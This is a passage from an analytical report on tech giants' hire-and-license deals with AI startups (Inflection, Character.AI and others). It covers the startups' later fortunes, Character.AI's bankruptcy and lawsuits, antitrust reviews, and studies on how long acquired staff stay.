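Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive in March 2024, had worked on user experience and augmented reality. He assembled a new group of managers, including Ted Shelton as chief operating officer. They took over a well-liked chatbot and a large model, but almost all of the people who had made them had left.

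Their first plan was to sell to businesses, and Inflection cut back its chatbot, Pi, as a result. It withdrew Pi from Messenger and WhatsApp, so people could use it only through the company's own app and website. In August 2024 it limited the number of messages that free users could send. White told Axios, in *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), that some people were sending many messages a minute for hours at a time. Neowin reported that the company wanted to save its resources for the business product. To make the changes easier for users, Inflection supported a tool that let them export their conversations for use elsewhere.

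Inflection released the business product later in 2024 with new models called Inflection 3.0. Companies could adapt the models with their own data and rules, and a partnership with the automation company UiPath would connect them to office software. Shelton's main selling point was that customers would own their AI, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*. Inflection could sell these models because Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive.

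Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that, a year after the deal, White was still focusing on practical business uses and the conversational and emotional skills that had made Pi distinctive. But progress seems to have been slow. In a letter on the company's website in August 2025, he wrote that Inflection AI was working with "pioneering early customers" and asked readers to "stay tuned". A company with a thriving product would normally have named some customers within 17 months of turning to the business market.

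Inflection returned to the consumer market in July 2026, when it announced an updated version of Pi with better voice and memory, an experimental product called Pi Journeys, and a research program called Inflection AI Labs (Inflection AI, 2026). Pi Journeys adapts to a stage of the user's life, such as becoming a parent or changing careers, and keeps track of the people who matter to them. White was still chief executive, and Hoffman, the founder who had not gone to Microsoft, endorsed the plan. Suleyman, Inflection's former chief executive, had by then given up consumer products at Microsoft.

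White argues that most AI companies now concentrate on businesses and programmers and have left everyday life to others. Inflection says in VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* that it has not given up on business customers. It wants to test ideas quickly on consumers and offer the successful ones to companies within about six months. The plan is sensible for a small company, but it is Inflection's second change of direction in just over two years.

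Inflection's products now combine several models that it has tuned for particular purposes, instead of relying on a single model of its own. This is much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch. Inflection could hardly have kept training such models, since Microsoft had hired the people who did that work and the licence payment went largely to investors.

In late 2026, Inflection is smaller and less ambitious than when it raised $1.5 billion, but it still makes products. It has fared visibly better than Covariant, which had published nothing for a year and a half, and there is more recent news of it than of Adept. It does not appear to have released its revenue or Pi's current user numbers, so it is unclear whether the new products bring in enough money to last.

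## Google and Character.AI: a star hire leaves and the startup goes bankrupt

Google made the most expensive of the four deals and kept Noam Shazeer, the person it mainly wanted, for about 22 months. On 17 June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Character.AI, the chatbot startup he had left to join Google, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It was already losing money before Google made its offer, and Google's payment probably kept it in business longer.

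### The terms of August 2024

Google announced the deal on 2 August 2024. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, returned with some of their researchers (Fortune, 2024). By Haekens's count, 30 of the startup's 130 people moved. They joined Google DeepMind, the company's main AI research group, which develops the Gemini models.

Google also received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, and did not disclose what it paid. Later reports put the total at $2.7 billion, which Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, describes as the price of both the people and the technology.

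Google paid $2.7 billion, or about $90 million for each of the 30 people. The same rough calculation gives $9 million to $11 million per person for Inflection, Covariant and Adept. If 30 good researchers cost $10 million each, the team accounts for only $300 million of the price. Google did not take over Character.AI's popular app, and it had strong language models of its own, so the licence can hardly have been worth the other $2.4 billion to it. Google probably wanted Shazeer in particular, and the shareholders knew it. They also seem to have had an alternative, since the startup had considered a deal with Meta, according to The Information's *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals*.

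Neither company has published how they divided the money. Part of it bought out the investors, who had put in $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. If that gave them 15 percent of the shares, and Google's payment valued the whole company at $2.7 billion, they received $405 million, or 2.7 times their money in less than a year and a half. The real figure was probably lower, because some of the $2.7 billion must have stayed with the startup. Even half that multiple would be better than what Adept's investors got, since they roughly broke even.

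The founders also profited. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares. It is unclear how much went to the roughly 100 employees who stayed.

### Why Google wanted Shazeer back

Shazeer first joined Google in 2000, when it had a few hundred employees. He is best known for co-writing *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with seven others. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Two of his co-authors, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, later co-founded Adept.

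Earlier language models read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. They were slow to train and tended to lose details from early in the text. A transformer instead compares tokens with one another directly. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The value holds the information that the model will use if the score is high. In the paper's notation, the whole calculation is

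Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three other tokens, the weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the model mixes the three values in those proportions. Without the division by √d, longer keys would produce larger scores, and nearly all the weight would fall on a single token. Chips can do these comparisons for a whole text at once during training, which made much larger models practical.

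The paper describes its authors as equal contributors, but a note credits Shazeer with proposing this scaled form of attention and running several such calculations, called heads, in parallel. He was also the lead author of another 2017 paper that made the mixture of experts work on a large scale. Ergo, the model from Pieter Abbeel's group at Amazon, uses that design, so one of its main ideas comes from a man Google hired.

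In 2019 Shazeer published, as sole author, a method for reducing the memory transformers need when generating text. A chatbot writing a reply has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in memory, normally with a separate set for each attention head. Shazeer let all the heads share one set, which makes the stored data 64 times smaller in a model with 64 heads. This saving matters a great deal to a company whose users chat for hours.

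Google could use all of this without him. The ideas were in published papers, and Gemini 1.5, which Google released six months before he came back, was already a mixture of experts. Google was paying for his future ideas. It had also lost him once before, when he and De Freitas left after the company, out of caution, declined to release a chatbot they had built there.

### What Shazeer did for Gemini

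Google made Shazeer a vice president of engineering and one of the technical leaders of Gemini, alongside chief scientist Jeff Dean and researcher Oriol Vinyals. Google had released the first Gemini models eight months before he returned.

Shazeer's clearest public connection is with reasoning models. In December 2024, four months after he returned to Google, he introduced an experimental one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, though this does not show that he invented its methods. OpenAI had released a reasoning model three months earlier, so Google would have built one even without him, but he may have improved it or got it out sooner.

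It is even harder to connect Shazeer with particular improvements in the later versions. Google's technical reports on Gemini list more than a thousand contributors and do not identify which work the people from Character.AI did. As one of three technical leaders, he presumably influenced which experiments got computing power and which methods went into the next model, so he could have had a large effect on Gemini that does not appear in any public record.

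Even less is known about the others who returned to Google with Shazeer. It is unclear what De Freitas has worked on since or whether he is still there. The same is true of the roughly 28 researchers who came with them, so this team's retention rate, unlike Adept's, cannot be calculated.

### The move to OpenAI

Shazeer announced his departure on X. He called it "a difficult decision" and praised his team at Google, but did not explain why he was leaving. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's earliest days and that it had "only" taken ten years. Google thanked Shazeer for his "meaningful contributions".

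Money may have been one reason Shazeer left. OpenAI had filed privately for a stock market listing in May, and shares in a company about to go public can be worth a great deal to a new employee. But he was already very rich, partly because of Google, and it is unclear how much pay he gave up by leaving.

An unnamed vice president at a company that resells Google's cloud services told Haranas that the departures of Shazeer and another Google executive were "a bit of a sting". But he was not worried about Gemini, because he thought Google had "a deep bench".

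His view gained support four months later, in October 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first. Shazeer may still have been important, since a large model takes many months to develop and he was probably still at Google for part of that time. The models that Google starts after his departure will be a better test.

It is unclear who took over Shazeer's part of the work. With three technical leaders, Google may not have needed a direct replacement. Seven weeks after his announcement, Google told its DeepMind staff about further changes in a message published as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The timing suggests that his departure could have led to these changes, but there is no evidence that it did.

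Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls the deal a "complete and total fail", largely because Google got less than two years of Shazeer's time, or about $120 million a month if the whole $2.7 billion was for him. This is a fair complaint about retention, but it ignores what he did in those 22 months. Google also kept him away from OpenAI, which must have been worth something if Altman had wanted him for a decade, but he has now taken nearly two years of knowledge about Gemini there. Google's models have done well since 2024, but the public evidence does not show whether Shazeer improved them enough to justify the price.

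### From building models to running an app

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Its founders said at the time that the service would spread "personalized superintelligence", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

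By the summer of 2024 the plan was in trouble. A techyes article from the time of the Google deal reports that subscriptions fell far short of covering costs, and that staff from the main investor, Andreessen Horowitz, were essentially running significant parts of the company. Freely available models were improving, so it made less sense for a startup to pay to train its own. In the week of the Google deal, Meta also began letting people make their own chatbots on Instagram.

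After its founders left, Character.AI stopped building its own large models. "We are no longer doing that," Karandeep Anand told Wired, in remarks quoted by Futurism. Anand, a former executive at Meta and the financial company Brex, became chief executive in June 2025. The company would instead use open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, tune them for its characters and concentrate on entertainment.

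Anand also looked for new revenue. In August 2025 the company launched a feed for sharing AI-generated videos and sold ads to brands such as Yelp, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company added in-app purchases in early 2026. By then it had already discussed a sale with potential buyers, as Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported a year after the Google deal in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*.

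Character.AI's finances became public in October 2026, when its new chief executive, Colin Adams, described them to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats the main figures from a report by 404 Media. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. The table compares that peak with what the company spent on computing alone.

| Period | Computing cost per month | Share covered by the best month's revenue |
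|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | 38% |
| 2025 | $10 million | 53% |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million | 76% |

The switch to open models and cheaper chips helped cut computing costs by about half in two years. But subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month and sometimes brought in less than $1 million. The company described its August 2026 losses as an improvement, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

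Heavy use costs a chatbot company more than it costs most app makers, because each reply takes computing power. Another hour of use costs a social network almost nothing. Character.AI's most devoted users were therefore also its most expensive, unless they paid or looked at enough advertisements. Inflection had the same problem with Pi on a smaller scale.

### The lawsuits and the limits on minors

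In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, and she alleged that long and intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots had led to his death. Other families filed similar suits. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company and both founders as defendants. Character.AI and Google settled several of the families' cases in January 2026. Employees had worried about the effects on children before the Google deal, according to The Information's *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*.

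Google was a defendant in these cases and took part in the settlement, even though the deal was structured so that it never owned Character.AI. Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to have faced similar cases, probably because the startups they hired from worked on office agents, warehouse robots and Pi, which did not lead to such claims.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories. The ban shrank the company's audience. State attorneys general later counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. If minors had brought in a tenth of the revenue, losing all of it would have cost about $530,000 a month at the peak. The true loss may have been larger, since some children give a false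 age and teenagers may have used the app more than adults did.

### Disney hires the second chief executive

In September 2026, Disney hired Anand as its first chief technology officer. Siegler writes that he started in early October and took many of Character.AI's technical staff with him. A year earlier, Disney had sent the startup a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission.

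Court papers show that Character.AI and Disney were already working together before the bankruptcy. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces an official notice, mentions a services agreement with Disney dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing. Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Disney has also said it will hire most of the workforce, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

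Disney was hiring the chief executive and much of the staff and paying for a non-exclusive licence, without buying the company. This was effectively a hire-and-license deal, the startup's second in just over two years. The main difference is that a bankruptcy court has to approve the licence and other companies could bid against Disney.

Disney's licence is non-exclusive, according to the company's own announcement, which contradicts Siegler's argument that Disney got a better bargain than Google by buying "actual IP" rather than non-exclusive rights. Disney paid $20 million, less than 1 percent of what Google paid. The technology was two years older by then and the seller was desperate, but the gap supports the view that Google paid almost entirely for people.

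### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets under court supervision. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Judge Brendan L. Shannon is hearing the case in Delaware.

Character.AI chose a sale under Section 363 of the bankruptcy code. The buyer in such a sale normally receives the assets free of the seller's old debts, which makes them easier to sell. The seller often starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price, and then holds an auction. Disney was the stalking horse for the licence. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC opened the bidding for the app and the rest of the business at $10 million. It had been registered one day before Character.AI named it as a bidder. The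 judge approved the arrangement on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs, and the company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The auction on 1 December more than doubled the cash offer for the app. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that another bidder, Immersive Holdings, bid as much as $22.5 million in cash and will get the business if the winner's purchase falls through.

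| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $24.7 million in cash; more than $32 million in all | $20 million |
| What it gets | The brand, website, apps, AI models and adult users' accounts and chats | A non-exclusive licence, including training and safety code, and certain legal claims |
| What it does not get | Accounts and data of users under 18 | User data and finished models |

Neither sale was final in early December 2026. The court planned to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them by the end of the month. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had objected to transferring private conversations, especially those of children. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that they also wanted the buyer to remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy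 promises. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep running the platform and would receive no data from under-18 accounts.

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debts. If Character.AI kept losing $8.5 million a month from the filing through December, that would use up another $22 million. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so anyone who still holds shares will probably get nothing. The investors the company bought out in 2024 avoided that loss.

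### Did the Google deal cause the bankruptcy?

Siegler thinks the deal caused much of the damage. In his view, Google "gutted" the company by taking Shazeer and several of his best people, although he concedes the safety problems had started earlier. PYMNTS argues more generally that such deals often leave the remaining startup struggling to survive.

Character.AI pointed to other causes. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Adams told the court that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". A bankrupt company has a reason to blame outsiders such as regulators, but the admission about profitability does not flatter the company and fits what was known in 2024.

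The lawsuits alone probably did not ruin the company. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on its employees, or about $9.5 million a month. Even if it had matched its best monthly revenue every month and paid nothing for lawyers, marketing or offices, it would have lost $4.2 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the filings. But besides adding legal bills, the litigation probably frightened off buyers and investors, and it pushed the company into giving up its youngest users.

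The effect of competition is harder to measure because there are no good public figures on how many users left Character.AI for a rival. Meta copied the idea of user-made characters, and general assistants such as ChatGPT could also play characters on request, which may explain why so few people paid for Character.AI. The app still had millions of users when it went bankrupt, so its main difficulty seems to have been earning money from them.

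Without Google, Character.AI would have needed another big investment or a different buyer. It was already spending $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, and its founders' plan to keep training large models would have required much more. OODA Loop (2024) described that year's deals as rescues of startups that were struggling to survive.

A rough calculation supports the idea of a rescue. Suppose Character.AI earned its record $5.3 million every month after the deal, its computing costs matched the yearly averages, and it had no other expenses until 2026. It would still have lost about $130 million between August 2024 and August 2026, and the real losses must have been larger. Unpaid debts account for about $50 million, so the company had at least $80 million from another source, most likely the money from Google.

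But the deal also made recovery harder. Shazeer's reputation had helped the company raise $150 million when it had no revenue, and Anand had no such advantage when he looked for money in 2025. The company also lost Shazeer's expertise in making chatbots cheaper to run, which it needed. Adams told the court that many employees had quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", and the founders' departure must have added to those doubts.

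How the money was divided may have mattered more than the loss of any one person. Google's $2.7 billion would have covered losses of $8.5 million a month for 26 years, and a tenth of it would have kept Character.AI going for more than two and a half years. Most of the money evidently went to shareholders, who had little reason to leave more in a business that had never made a profit. More time would have helped only if the company had found a way to earn more from each user or spend less.

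Character.AI would therefore probably have failed or been sold without the Google deal, perhaps as early as 2025. The deal gave it about two years but took away the people most likely to use that time well.

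## How competition authorities treated the deals

Authorities in Britain, Germany and the European Union concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft never bought the company. None of them stopped it. American authorities have looked into three of the four deals but not published a finding on any of them.

### When does hiring a team count as a merger?

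In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy shares or assets if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies must report large purchases and then wait up to 30 days. The law firm Torys (2026) puts the current threshold for most reviews at $133.9 million. A deal that companies don't have to report can still break the Clayton Act, but the authorities may learn of it only after the engineers have started their new jobs. Fridman notes that by then it is very difficult to pull the team out again.

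All four deals were probably large enough to report, so the dispute is about what the buyers bought. The think tank American Action Forum explains that the reporting duty applies only to purchases of voting shares or assets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took no shares, employees are not property, and the startups still owned the technology they licensed.

Fridman argues that the buyers acquired an asset: the know-how that the employees brought with them. She cites a 1960 ruling in which a federal court said that "assets" in the Clayton Act was not a technical term and covered many kinds of transaction. She also thinks the payments were too large for licences alone. As of 2018, the highest upfront fee for a licence to a blockbuster drug was $240 million, and Google paid 11 times that for Character.AI's technology and people. But the authorities have usually counted only tangible property when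 measuring assets, and very little case law deals with know-how.

The FTC can also penalize companies that arrange a deal to avoid reporting it. In 2019 it accused Canon and Toshiba of doing so when Canon took over a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba had sold the voting shares to a third company for $900 and a single non-voting share to Canon for $6 billion. The two companies paid $5 million to settle, less than 0.1 percent of the price. Fridman sees a parallel with the AI deals, but it is loose because Canon was going to own the subsidiary in the end, whereas Microsoft never planned to own Inflection.

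The British rules are wider. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common control, and an enterprise can be any part of a business's activities. The deal must also meet a size threshold, based on either the target's British turnover or a combined share of at least 25 percent of some product or service. Ordinary recruitment does not count as acquiring an enterprise. The Supreme Court has distinguished between buying "bare assets", such as equipment or the labor of new employees, and taking over a combination of assets that already works as a business.

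### Why Britain reviewed the Inflection deal and cleared it

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal seven weeks later, according to *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Microsoft had argued that there was nothing to review because each employee had resigned and accepted a job individually, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned Pi and all of its technology.

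The CMA rejected this in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft had made its job offers only after Inflection agreed not to sue over them, and it got nearly the whole team, with its shared projects and habits of working together, which it could not have bought on the open market. The team then continued its work on consumer AI at Microsoft, while Inflection needed some of its former employees to come back and help during a transition period. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without a licence, which would bring many more deals within its reach.

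The test of size was harder to meet. Inflection's British turnover was too low, so the CMA used shares of visits to chatbot websites. Pi and Copilot each had at most 5 percent. The CMA reached 60 to 70 percent by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it said Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the deal would have failed the 25 percent test on these figures. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA later confirmed that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, the lowest of three levels of control in British law. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude had at most 10 percent of British visits, so the CMA might have found it harder to review a similar deal by Amazon.

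The CMA cleared the deal because it thought Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits, and its share was flat in early 2024 while many rivals grew. Few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned Inflection. Inflection considered emotional intelligence its main advantage, but this did not impress competitors, who could copy it if customers came to value it. Inflection's business product was at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA asked saw nothing special in it.

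### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger. According to its statement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and Inflection had announced that it would turn to a different business. The deal was below the EU's size thresholds, so the Commission could review it only because seven member states had asked it to.

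On 3 September 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a national authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. The Dutch authority, ACM, and the other authorities withdrew their requests for that reason. The Commission closed the case on 18 September without deciding whether the deal harmed competition. ACM now wants the power to examine small deals. The Commission published draft merger guidelines in the first half of 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), but guidelines do not change the size thresholds.

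Germany's authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), called Microsoft's deal with Inflection a "de facto takeover" that was subject to German merger control in principle. It did not review the deal's effects, because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

### The American inquiries

Fridman reports that the FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026. The FTC also asked questions about Amazon's deal with Adept in 2024, again without a public result.

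The Justice Department told Google that it was examining whether the Character.AI deal was structured to avoid a merger review, according to *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025). *DOJ Opens Antitrust Probe of Google’s AI Partnership with Character.AI* (PYMNTS, 2025) describes this as an early-stage civil inquiry. It is unclear whether the inquiry is continuing. Undoing the deal would make little sense now that Noam Shazeer has left Google and Character.AI is bankrupt, but a penalty for failing to report the deal might still be possible.

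| Deal | Authority | Conclusion | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | British CMA | A merger, but no serious harm to competition | Cleared in September 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission | A merger; no decision on harm | Closed in September 2024 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | German Bundeskartellamt | A merger; too little German business to review | Closed in November 2024 |
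| Microsoft and Inflection | US FTC | None published | No known outcome |
| Amazon and Adept | US FTC | None published | No known outcome |
| Amazon and Covariant | None known, despite a whistleblower's complaint | None published | No known review |
| Google and Character.AI | US Justice Department | None published | No known outcome |

American officials have talked much more about these deals in 2026. In January, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency intended to investigate deals that companies had not reported, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In March, the two agencies asked for public comments through the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). They wrote that some deals left a startup "intact but not competitively viable" and that they were considering new rules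 for reverse acquihires and some non-exclusive licences. The comment period ended on 26 May, but the FTC does not appear to have issued such a rule since.

A new rule might not survive in court. In February 2026, after the Chamber of Commerce sued, a federal judge in Texas struck down the longer reporting form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. The FTC has appealed. The ruling did not directly affect hire-and-license deals, because the form covered only what companies had to tell the authorities about deals they already had to report. But the Chamber or another business group could well challenge a rule that made many more deals reportable.

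Ferguson told the news service MLex (2026) in June that the FTC was getting better at finding these deals before they closed. He also told companies that they no longer needed the hire-and-license structure, because he would not delay a lawful purchase. Companies that used it mainly because they feared long reviews should now start buying startups outright, if they believe him. Those that keep making hire-and-license deals probably like the structure for other reasons, such as its price, or do not trust his promise.

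### How the European judgments look now

The CMA predicted that Inflection was unlikely to become a strong competitor to Microsoft. Inflection's small size today is weak evidence for that prediction, because the company lost nearly all of its staff in the deal. The team's later work at Microsoft is a better test, and the results are mixed. Copilot still had a low single-digit share of chatbot use after the team had worked on it for two years, which supports the CMA's doubts about the team's consumer products.

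The CMA was probably too pessimistic about the team's ability to build models. It concluded that Inflection lacked strong "innovation capabilities" compared with its competitors, yet by late 2026 a Microsoft group led by two of Inflection's founders had trained a base model about as good as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The group had far more money and computing power than Inflection did, so the CMA may still have been right about the company.

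The CMA also treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one competitor, which was reasonable in 2024. The two companies have since become rivals in building models, partly because of the people Microsoft hired from Inflection. The deal may therefore have weakened Inflection but helped Microsoft become a separate and much larger competitor.

The Commission's view that Microsoft had taken over Inflection's place in the chatbot market has held up less well. Inflection kept Pi and has since returned to the consumer market.

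The FTC's description of startups that are intact but not viable fits Character.AI and perhaps Covariant, judging by Covariant's silence. That does not show that the deals caused the companies' problems.

### Did the deals remove independent rivals?

Those who want stricter rules argue that the buyers removed competitors without having to defend a merger. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, points out that a startup may remain legally independent but lose the people and technology that could have made it a serious rival. Fridman adds that if a few giants absorb whole teams, engineers have fewer employers to choose from and new startups have fewer people to hire. She also rejects the idea that the startups were desperate and describes Inflection as a rising star.

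One counterargument is that these companies could not have remained rivals for long because they could not pay for the next round of training. This is convincing for Character.AI, which lost money throughout, and fairly convincing for Adept, which said that its original plan would have required a lot of fundraising. Ferguson told MLex that the market for language models as a whole was "so competitive right now" and that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to shut down a competitor.

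The reply is weaker for Inflection, which had raised about $1.5 billion. Computing for a model like Microsoft's latest would cost an estimated $73 million. If salaries, experiments and later training brought the total to ten times that, one such model would have used almost half of what Inflection had raised. Inflection had already spent much of its money by March 2024. It might have been able to train one more large model, but it could not have kept training new ones without much more revenue or new investors.

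It is weaker still for Covariant, which had paying customers and was not trying to build the largest language models. There is no public evidence that it was running out of money. Amazon wanted the technology for its own warehouses, so the harm, if any, would fall on other companies that needed warehouse robots, including retailers such as Covariant's customer Otto Group. The Covariant deal may therefore best support the argument about lost competition, but it is the only one of the four that no authority is known to have investigated.

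A startup can also compete without training its own large models. Character.AI and Inflection both later built products with other developers' models, and Adept's original team could have tried to sell office agents the same way. High training costs would have left fewer independent model builders, but not necessarily fewer independent products.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the argument:

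- **The startup's finances.** Its cash and monthly spending when it signed would show how long it could have continued.
- **Other offers.** If investors or smaller companies had made a realistic offer that the founders turned down, the startup had another way to survive. If dozens of investors had refused, it probably did not.
- **The buyer's internal documents.** Plans to weaken a competitor would be strong evidence of harm. Ferguson said he was ready to act if the FTC found such documents.
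- **Similar startups that made no such deal.** If most of them raised more money and kept competing, the deals look more harmful. The comparison would be imperfect, because the strongest startups may be the ones that can afford to refuse.

Only the CMA has published much of this kind, and only about Inflection. It found little sign that Microsoft saw Inflection as a threat, but it redacted most of what it learned about Inflection's difficulties from the published decision. The CMA had no evidence that Inflection's position would have changed without the deal, so it compared the deal with conditions in early 2024 and did not decide whether the company would have run out of money.

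Some founders hired in these four deals have since left, mostly for other established companies, and none of them is known to have started a new company. So far, this gives little support to Microsoft's claim to the CMA that AI teams often leave established companies and build strong new competitors. If Microsoft is right, a deal might remove a rival only for a while.

These moves weaken the claim that the buyers are hoarding talent, since other companies could still hire some of the best people within two years. They do much less to weaken the argument that the deals removed independent rivals, because a researcher who goes from Amazon to Meta does not replace the startup whose team Amazon hired. The known cases are also mostly famous founders, who can find a job almost anywhere. Judging the effect on ordinary engineers would require knowing where the other hires went and whether any started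 companies.

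## What research on acquired staff says, and how to judge a deal

Two large studies, using different data, found that technology workers who join a large company because it bought their startup leave sooner than its regular hires. Both studies cover purchases of whole companies, so they give only a rough idea of how many people Amazon, Microsoft and Google should have expected to lose.

### How much sooner acquired workers leave

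In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers. He found about 3,700 high-tech startups, all less than ten years old, that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared some 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. He left out founders and the earliest employees, who may have had a say in the sale, but the results were similar when he included them.

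| Share who had left the buyer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hires | 11% | 35% | 52% |
| Acquired workers | 33% | 49% | 61% |
| Difference | 22 points | 14 points | 9 points |

The years are calendar years after the year of the purchase, and a worker counts as gone only if the buyer paid them no wages in that year. The difference shrinks because many acquired workers who dislike the new employer leave early, while ordinary hires leave more gradually.

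Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because they did not choose their new employer. To test this, he measured how often people who left each company went on to join startups, and counted a startup and its buyer as mismatched if the rate was higher for the startup. In the first year, acquired workers' departure rate exceeded that of ordinary hires by 25 percentage points when the companies were mismatched and by 17 points when they were not. Ordinary hires from mismatched employers left no more often than other ordinary hires, presumably because they knew what they were choosing.

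Kim thinks it is unlikely that buyers kept the technology and dismissed the staff, although the records do not show who resigned and who lost their job. He counted only people who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and those who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. Turnover was also no higher at startups that owned patents, where buyers had the most reason to keep the technology and dismiss the staff.

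Two of Kim's other results matter for AI deals. The best-paid acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on. Kim suggests that they waited for their first shares to vest, usually after one year. Buyers also improved with practice, with each earlier startup purchase reducing the effect of a mismatch by about one percentage point.

In a later version of the research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim (2024) found a smaller difference when the founders stayed together and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Amazon gave the Adept team its own lab but lost most of the founders. Microsoft kept both of the Inflection founders it hired, which suggests it also kept more of the ordinary staff, though it has not published the numbers.

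### Senior staff and founders

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached the same main conclusion from more than 30 million résumés. They studied two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed startups and matched each acquired employee with a similar person who joined the same buyer directly in the same year. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart gave the example of two back-end developers, one acquired and the other recruited, who both had 12 years of experience and computer science degrees from top-ten programs.

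The acquired employees left at a much higher rate, and the difference grew with rank and education. It was largest in important executive, technical, business development and sales jobs, so a buyer is most likely to lose the people it wanted most. Stuart explains that people who chose a startup may not enjoy working for a large company, and that the sale often gives them enough money to leave. He began the research because he suspected that large companies were overpaying for staff who would soon move on.

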